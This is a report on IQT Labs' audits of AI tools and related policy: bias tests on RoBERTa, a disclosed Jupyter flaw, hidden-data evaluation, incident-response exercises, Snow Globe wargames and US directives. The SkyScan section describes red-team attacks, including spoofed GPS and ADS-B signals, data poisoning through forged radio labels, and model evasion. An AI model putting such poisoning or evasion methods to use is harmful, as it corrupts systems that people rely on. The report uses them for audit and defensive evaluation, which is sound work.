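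The audit did not settle how many languages a test should cover. IQT Labs said it tried over a dozen before Saisiyat, although Manafi and Krishnaswamy count only eight foreign languages in the team's published paper on the experiment. Testing all of the world's more than 7,000 languages would take far more time and people than the few months and small team that Brennen considers practical for an audit, and it would be pointless for most users. An office that reads reports from Somalia needs to know how the model handles Somali, Arabic and Swahili names, and a passing result on Finnish names would not help it. If the subword account is right, auditors could also select names by spelling instead of language, starting with those that break into unusually rare pieces.

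### The flaw in Jupyter

Ashley had no finished tool to attack, so he had to decide what software people would probably use to run RoBERTa. He picked Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a web browser that has millions of users, including the Labs' own data scientists. According to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa: A Case Study in Cybersecurity*, he set out on 25 April 2022 to reproduce a known attack on an old version of Jupyter Notebook. It did not behave as he expected, and while working out why, he found a previously unreported flaw.

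Jupyter left hidden files out of its directory listings, but it did not check whether a file was hidden when a logged-in user requested it by name. Hidden files often contain passwords or system settings. An intruder who got into a user's session might have been able to read or change these files, depending on the folder in which the user had started Jupyter. Many users would have been safe, but Jupyter is so widely used that the flaw could still have exposed a lot of people.

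The Labs already had a procedure for this, which Ashley and his colleague Charlie Lewis had sketched a year earlier after finding a more serious flaw in another tool during a project on 5G networks:

1. Confirm the flaw and, if useful, build a demonstration.
2. Contact the developers of the software.
3. Request an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.
4. Write a fix, if the team wants to.
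5. Keep quiet for 60 to 90 days, so that the developers can release a patch before attackers learn of the problem.

Ashley spent a week confirming the flaw before he contacted Jupyter's developers. They published two security advisories, one for Jupyter Notebook and one for the related Jupyter Server, which had the same fault. He then went through the source code line by line and, with the developers' feedback, designed a patch that added the missing check on individual files. The process took about seven weeks from the discovery.

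This was probably the audit's most useful practical result, since it fixed a real problem for people who had never heard of RoBERTa. It was also lucky, as Ashley later realised that he had found the flaw only because he had been running the old attack incorrectly. The case is good evidence that the software around a model deserves attention, but it is weak evidence of how often an audit like this one would find such a flaw.

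### Daisy Bell, a scanner for shared models

RoBERTa and Jupyter are both part of a supply chain, the outside code and models that people use to build a product. The Labs had worked on threats to open-source software before, and Ashley's disclosures were part of the same effort. Shared models can also be biased, and a developer who downloads one from Hugging Face, the most popular site for them, can find a bias only by running the model on suitable examples, not by reading the code.

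The Labs therefore turned their name tests into a free program, Daisy Bell, named after the song that the computer HAL 9000 sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the program identifies the model's tasks and runs the relevant tests. It can also scan some chatbots. IQT Labs describe it as alpha (early, unfinished) software that focuses on bias. Because tests of resistance to attack were still among the planned additions, a clean result does not show that a model is secure.

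Few people seem to have adopted daisybell. About two years after its first release, its page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, listed 71 downloads in the previous month and no new release for more than a year. But the name test itself was used again.

### From an audit to an evaluation authority

Each of the Labs' audits took months and covered one system, but developers release new models much faster. In 2024, Chadda and Brennen of the Labs published a paper with Sean McGregor and Jesse Hostetler of the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, a non-profit with roots in product-safety testing. The paper proposes an "evaluation authority", a trusted organisation that maintains secured, automated tests and runs them on any model a developer submits. Chadda had earlier compared the idea to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household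 products.

An evaluation authority takes a model, a dataset and a test as inputs. The developer either names a model on Hugging Face or uploads one in a standard package. The authority runs the model on the dataset inside its own system, where the developer cannot see the data, and the test turns the model's answers into scores. The developer then gets a dated report with the overall scores but not the individual examples. If the developer later changes the model, the authority can rerun the test and compare the two reports.

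The secrecy is a response to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer who could see the names in the test could train her model on them, which would raise its score without necessarily making it better at finding other names. For this reason, Chadda and colleagues distinguish evaluation authorities from benchmarks, which developers inevitably target because they use them to improve their models. The drawback is that a developer may learn that her model does badly on Somali names without learning which ones it missed. Chadda and colleagues accept this because they want her to fix the general problem instead of patching single cases.

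They built a working version and tried it on two kinds of model. In the first trial, they ran the name test on three NER models from Hugging Face, based on XLM-RoBERTa, BERT and CamemBERT, a French model related to RoBERTa. The report compares the models' scores but deliberately recommends none of them, since the best choice depends on the languages a user needs. In the second trial, they tested six ResNets, image classifiers of the same design but different depths, on pictures with blur and other common defects. They imagined a user who wants the smallest model that performs acceptably on such images. This trial showed that the system can handle other kinds of model, but it could not show that keeping test data secret works, because the images came from a published research dataset.

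Chadda and colleagues argue that such tests could stop past failures from happening again, and they discuss three incidents at Facebook. Its filters blocked legitimate news posts about COVID-19, flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, an English landmark, as offensive, and failed to catch propaganda for the terrorist group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Swahili. They acknowledge that they can only guess whether NER caused any of these failures. Even if it did, their test covers only the names of people, while the three cases involved news outlets, a landmark and an organisation. These cases would need new tests, and Chadda and colleagues describe some for the al-Shabaab case but did not carry them out.

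An evaluation authority provides the tests that the intelligence community's ethics framework lacked, but it sets no thresholds because Chadda and colleagues doubt that anyone can defend a single standard of "good enough". They hope public comparison will push companies to improve.

### Whether hidden data stays hidden

A secret test set can leak even if nobody ever sees it. Suppose that a developer submits twenty slightly different versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. She has begun to fit the hidden examples without looking at them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an upper limit on the leak. With n test examples and s submissions, a developer can extract information on the order of

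s ÷ √n

Doubling the number of submissions can double the leak, while halving the leak takes four times as many examples. Competition organisers therefore limit how often each entrant may submit.

This is awkward for an evaluation authority, because Chadda and colleagues want developers to come back with each new version and check whether an old problem is gone. The authority would have to ration submissions or keep collecting new data. Chadda and colleagues quote a textbook that recommends locking away a completely new test set after a disappointing result, before trying again. New data would be fairly cheap to collect for names, but for subtle failures that need expert labelling it could cost nearly as much as another audit.

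### Dyff

Hostetler developed Dyff, the software behind the evaluation authority, at a start-up called Alignment Labs before he joined UL's institute in 2023, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *About Us*. IQT Labs' main contribution was therefore the audit and the name test, and UL's institute has continued work on the software.

Dyff is still under development in 2026. piwheels' *dyff-client*, a page on a site that distributes Python software, lists dozens of releases between February 2024 and March 2026. The platform is free and open source, and organisations can install it on their own servers. An intelligence agency could in principle use it to test models on classified data without showing the data to outsiders, but there is no public sign that one has. The OECD's *Dyff*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases, and UL Research Institutes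 warns people in its *dyff package* not to use the software unless they are collaborating on the research project.

Testing on hidden data has spread further than the software, mostly in the field where the Labs began. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed to let UL's institute run its open competition for detecting AI-generated media, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). For a contest on spotting edited images, the Digital Safety Research Institute had entrants upload their detectors to its testing platform, which ran them on private datasets. Dyff also works this way, though the instructions for entrants do not name it. A related contest on synthetic video used a modified version of Hugging Face's competition software instead. According to *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026), the organisers released no data during the contest and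 cut each detector off from the internet so that no entrant could copy the test videos out.

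## Auditing hardware, preparing for AI failures and reaching government users (2023–2026)

For its third audit, which ended in January 2023, IQT Labs chose its own system, SkyScan. Unlike FakeFinder and RoBERTa, which are entirely software, SkyScan also has a camera and a radio receiver. Most aircraft broadcast their identity and position by radio in a format called ADS-B. SkyScan receives these broadcasts while photographing the aircraft and uses them to label the pictures, which a person would otherwise have to do. Developers can then use the labelled pictures to train a model that recognises types of aircraft.

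### How hardware widened the audit

The Labs published the report in May 2023. In *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, Ashley, Brennen and colleagues write that the audit covered the security of the "Capture Kit" (the equipment that collects the data), the security of the software that turns the data into a model, the ethics of automatic labelling, and bias in what the kit collects. As a hypothetical example of such bias, a kit beside a commercial airport would photograph many airliners and few fighter jets, and aircraft that did not broadcast would get no label. A model trained on those pictures would be best at recognising airliners.

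The hardware gave the auditors more to check and attackers more ways in. Ashley and colleagues sorted the hardware risks into technical, mechanical and architectural ones. These terms appear to refer to faults in electronics and signals, in physical parts, and in how the parts fit together, though the team's announcement does not define them. To judge how serious the risks were, the team designed and carried out ten attacks, including some that used false GPS or ADS-B signals and others that used data poisoning or adversarial inputs (model evasion). They named another "Model-in-the-Middle", after the man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder secretly intercepts messages between two parties.

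False radio signals are a particular problem for SkyScan because its labels come from the radio. Ordinary ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a forged one could in principle put the wrong label on a genuine picture, and a model trained on enough such pictures would learn the mistake. An attacker could therefore corrupt the training data without breaking into a computer. The announcement does not include how many of the ten attacks succeeded, and a success would show only that the attack is possible, not that anyone is likely to try it.

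### Five lessons from three audits

Later in 2023 Brennen drew five lessons from the audits and tied each to something that had happened in one of them:

1. An audit team needs more than data scientists. Two members of the SkyScan team, one of them a hardware specialist, together devised attacks that depended on both hardware and software. Brennen adds that a mixed team is not enough. The Labs began each audit by assuming that the tool was full of flaws and could do real harm.
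2. Auditors should examine a use, not just a model. The team could not say what a name missed by RoBERTa would cost until it had imagined an analyst who relied on the list.
3. Accuracy is not enough. One of FakeFinder's winning models had raised false alarms far more often for East Asian faces than for White ones.
4. Auditors should check all the software and equipment around a model, because attackers usually take the easiest way in. The flaw in Jupyter was the Labs' example.
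5. Users need to know what a tool cannot do. Brennen writes that FakeFinder's training on face swaps alone would not have been a concern if its makers had advertised it as a face-swap detector.

The third lesson is sound, even though the finding behind it rests on very few false alarms. A detector that is right about 98% of videos could still be wrong about every video of a group that appears in only 2% of them. The fifth lesson has the best evidence, since the competition's documentation confirms what the training data contained.

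The second lesson matters most in practice, because the seriousness of a bias or a blind spot depends on how people use the tool. It also means that auditors still lack set thresholds, as they did in 2021, when the intelligence community's ethics framework gave them only questions. In his 2023 talk to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Chadda told organisations to choose measures and thresholds that suited their own use.

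### Rehearsing a failure

Audits miss some faults, and retraining a model does not fix all the faults they find. At some point staff will have to decide, perhaps in a hurry, what to do when a tool fails. The Labs designed tabletop exercises to give people practice in making these decisions. Armed forces and emergency services also use this kind of role-play.

The simplest exercise is HAIWIRE, in which players draw a random AI incident and say how they would respond, then do the same for a series of complications. The Labs and Luminos.Law, the law firm formerly called BNH.ai, created a more elaborate one, Deepfake Incident Response. Its seven roles make up the AI incident response team of a US intelligence agency: data scientist, senior analyst, legal and privacy adviser, communications officer, information security officer, foreign liaison officer and deputy director. The agency's analysts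 have used a fictional version of FakeFinder to judge whether an important video is genuine. A moderator presents a report that the tool performs badly and then adds plot twists.

The National Defense University, which educates senior US officers and officials, ran the exercise in September 2023. Brennan and colleagues described it in *Joint Force Quarterly* in July 2025. Two of the article's four authors had taken part as students. Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer for 20 years, played the senior analyst. She distrusted FakeFinder from the start and tried to keep the team's confidence in the video at medium or low while human analysts checked it. She also wanted any mistake blamed on the tool rather than her analysts, which put her in conflict with the data scientist.

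Then a Chinese invasion of Taiwan became imminent in the scenario, and holding back the video looked more dangerous. After a heated debate, the group went ahead with the intelligence, which turned out to be wrong. The president's senior adviser in the story rebuked them sharply. Commander Hermie Mendoza, who played the deputy director, had put off the question of blame so that the team would speak candidly and focus on finding the cause.

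The group made the wrong decision even though it knew the tool was under suspicion. Neither student mentions agreeing beforehand on how to handle the tool's results while someone checked them. This suggests an agency needs such a rule as well as a good audit, but the evidence is thin. Both students wrote the article with the exercise's designer, and it includes no first-hand accounts from the other players. Nobody measured what participants knew before and after the exercise, or compared it with an ordinary lecture. Pagano-Wallace had already read about the dangers of AI models in class, so the exercise may have done little to make her suspicious.

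The article also does not say whether the group could have avoided the rebuke. If every choice in the script led to failure, the wrong decision reveals little about the players. Mendoza concluded that people come to trust machines more over time. That may be true, but one 90-minute session could not show it.

### A plan before deployment

In 2024 the Labs turned this approach into written advice, the *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. It mainly recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Brennen explains in her 2026 slides that it can take weeks to find out why a complicated AI system failed, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. For a tool like FakeFinder, the plan might be for analysts to stop using the scores for certain kinds of video, have a person check each of those videos, and warn readers of any report that had relied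 on the tool.

The Guidebook also recommends a broader policy covering nine topics:

1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to judge which incidents are urgent
4. how to reproduce and verify a reported failure
5. when to keep watching a problem and when to step in
6. how to preserve the affected systems and data, with a record of who has handled them
7. what to tell people during and after the incident
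8. who is accountable for the response
9. who will revise the policy over time

Most of these would belong in any computer-security plan. A security team normally looks for an intruder, closes the way in and restores a clean copy of the system. But when a detector is biased, there may be no intruder to find, and a restored backup would have the same bias. The team may also need many test runs to establish that there is a fault, because a model that fails on one video can succeed on the next.

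Specialists disagree about how much this changes. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarises the talks from its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. Robert Saul, who runs incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, argued that AI incidents call for "the same planning cycle" applied to new assets and new kinds of failure, not a new discipline. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also kept the usual cycle but thought that each phase breaks down at one point when AI systems act on their own. Containment, for instance, has to limit the system's permissions, whereas a security team would normally cut off part of a network. Both positions are compatible with a containment plan, and Saul recommended that each organisation prepare one for its AI infrastructure.

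The Guidebook uses one definition of an AI incident for both attacks and accidents. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation that opened the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating them. NIST would update its existing security guidance to cover attacks on AI and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Most of the 169 failures the Labs studied in 2021 would fall into the second group, for which there is less official guidance. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) confirms that NIST's standard incident guide, revised in 2025, is for cybersecurity incidents.

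### Snow Globe and the CIA

The Labs also built Snow Globe, a program in which language models play exercises like these, alone or with people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a design in which one model acts as moderator and others play the roles. At each move, the program gives a player the history of the game, a description of its character and a question about what it would do. In a game between opponents, the moderator is then instructed to turn the answers into an account of what happens next, including unexpected consequences. Snow Globe can play through HAIWIRE in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more.

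Hogan and Brennen tested whether the leaders' characters made any difference by running a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Two "doves" ended up in armed conflict once, a dove and a "hawk" four times, and two hawks 14 times. Chance could easily explain the difference between one and four, but is unlikely to explain the jump to 14. But the hawks' instructions told them to put national aims first even if that meant starting a war, so the result shows that the model followed its instructions. It is not evidence that the game predicts how real governments behave, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

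The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation then worked with In-Q-Tel to study how intelligence officers might use AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people, each with an AI assistant, planned a response to a geopolitical crisis. Players chose among assistants with different characters, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Strategist". The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o for this game after an earlier trial with a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. The smaller model had frustrated players who expected it to look up current events, and it tended to recommend negotiation even when this didn't suit its assigned character.

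Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had helped them or their team reach their goals. Neither figure is possible with six respondents giving whole-number scores, but both are possible with four, in which case "three-quarters" would be three people.

Every respondent agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but the article reports no check of its accuracy. Only one of the six players, the one most experienced at writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. This matters more for AI assurance than the ratings do, because the 169 failures often involved people who overestimated a tool.

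### What government bodies have taken up

The public record contains many talks and training sessions but little sign of adoption. Groups from the intelligence agencies played the deepfake exercise before the National Defense University did, but Brennan and colleagues do not say which agencies or how many people took part. These events were small compared with a four-hour exercise in June 2024, when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry.

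NIST has come closest to officially recognizing the Labs' work. Brennen gave a short talk at its May 2026 workshop, and Raunak and Cihon listed the Guidebook among seven existing resources, alongside publications from NIST itself and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The listing does not mean that NIST has endorsed the Labs' advice, but some of it may yet appear in future guidelines, because NIST planned to use the workshop's outcomes in them.

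Snow Globe is the best-documented case of an agency working with the Labs on AI, but it was a joint research project. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published the article about it with a notice that its views were not those of the government. Brennen states in slides that IQT is working with partners across the government "to promote adoption" of good practice in incident response, but this statement is not evidence that they have adopted it.

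No agency is publicly known to have changed a rule or a purchase because of the audits, the exercises or the Guidebook. This is only weak evidence that the work had no effect, because intelligence agencies could have made such changes without disclosing them, and participants may have asked better questions about tools back at work.

### The rules in late 2026

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires each intelligence agency to audit its AI periodically, including the associated hardware, software and data. The directive, signed in January 2025 and later amended, also requires each agency to have a process for dealing with unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased results. Both requirements resemble the Labs' advice, but the directive does not credit IQT, and other security specialists could have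 suggested the same things. The agencies audit themselves, and the directive does not require an outside auditor or set error rates.

The directive also strengthened the 2020 ethics framework that had guided the Labs. It requires agencies to apply safeguards, which must at least include following ethics guidance such as the framework "or successor documents". Other parts of the directive, including its rules on impact assessments and minimum risk practices, rely on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024.

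President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The parts of ICD 505 that depend on the Biden memorandum have therefore lost their basis, and it is unclear whether the whole directive counts as associated guidance. The ethics framework is four years older than the Biden memorandum, so the rescission probably does not cover it. The framework also has support in federal law, which requires the director's rules on AI to follow ODNI's ethics guidance, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

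The framework is therefore most likely still in effect in December 2026, though a new version could replace it. The intelligence community's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still lists it, but this is weak evidence because the page also lists the framework that accompanied the rescinded memorandum.

NSPM-11 applies to defence as well as intelligence. It makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The term is broader here than in the Labs' work, because it also means that no company can switch off a system on which US forces depend, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum defines AI incident response as dealing with "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", data loss and similar problems. This definition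 covers accidents as well as attacks, but perhaps not flaws present from the start, such as a detector that has always been bad at recognising some faces.

The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. By 3 October they were to develop a joint strategy for risk management and assurance, and submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could provide much of what the Labs found missing in 2021. Both dates have passed, but it is unclear from public records whether officials met them, and some of the methods may stay classified.

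*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' views of the change. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, expects the government to build its own ways of testing AI, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests through NIST. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the text but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calling the memorandum's promises on civil liberties "lip service".

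Nguyen also points out that the agencies depend on AI owned by private companies, which limits how far they can copy the Labs' method of examining open models and in-house tools. But NSPM-11 calls for partnerships with willing companies to help secure their most advanced AI, which may include joint red-team exercises.
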